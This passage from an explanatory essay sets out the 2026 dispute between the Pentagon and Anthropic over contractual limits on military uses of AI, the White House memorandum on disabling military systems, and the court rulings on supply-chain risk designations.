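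A developer that knows its AI has a weakness might want to forbid uses where that weakness matters. Such restrictions were one issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk.

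The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Elected governments and their courts decide what armed forces may do, and a company that could withdraw its software during a battle would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to voters. The White House memorandum accordingly requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed.

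The argument for limits in a developer's contract is that a lawful use of a model may still be unreliable. The law may permit a weapon that chooses its own targets even when the developer's tests show that its model is not good enough to do so. With a contractual limit, unlike a remote switch, the armed forces know about the restriction before they plan a mission and can choose another supplier. However, a developer rarely knows the military situation, and a broad ban could rule out a use that would save lives.

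The courts have so far ruled only on the government's retaliation, with mixed results. An appeals court upheld one supply-chain designation 2–1 on September 25, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither ruling settles who would answer for a strike that used a model against its developer's advice. If the government insists on deciding every lawful use, it has less excuse for blaming the developer afterwards and a stronger duty to pass the developer's warnings on to the operator.
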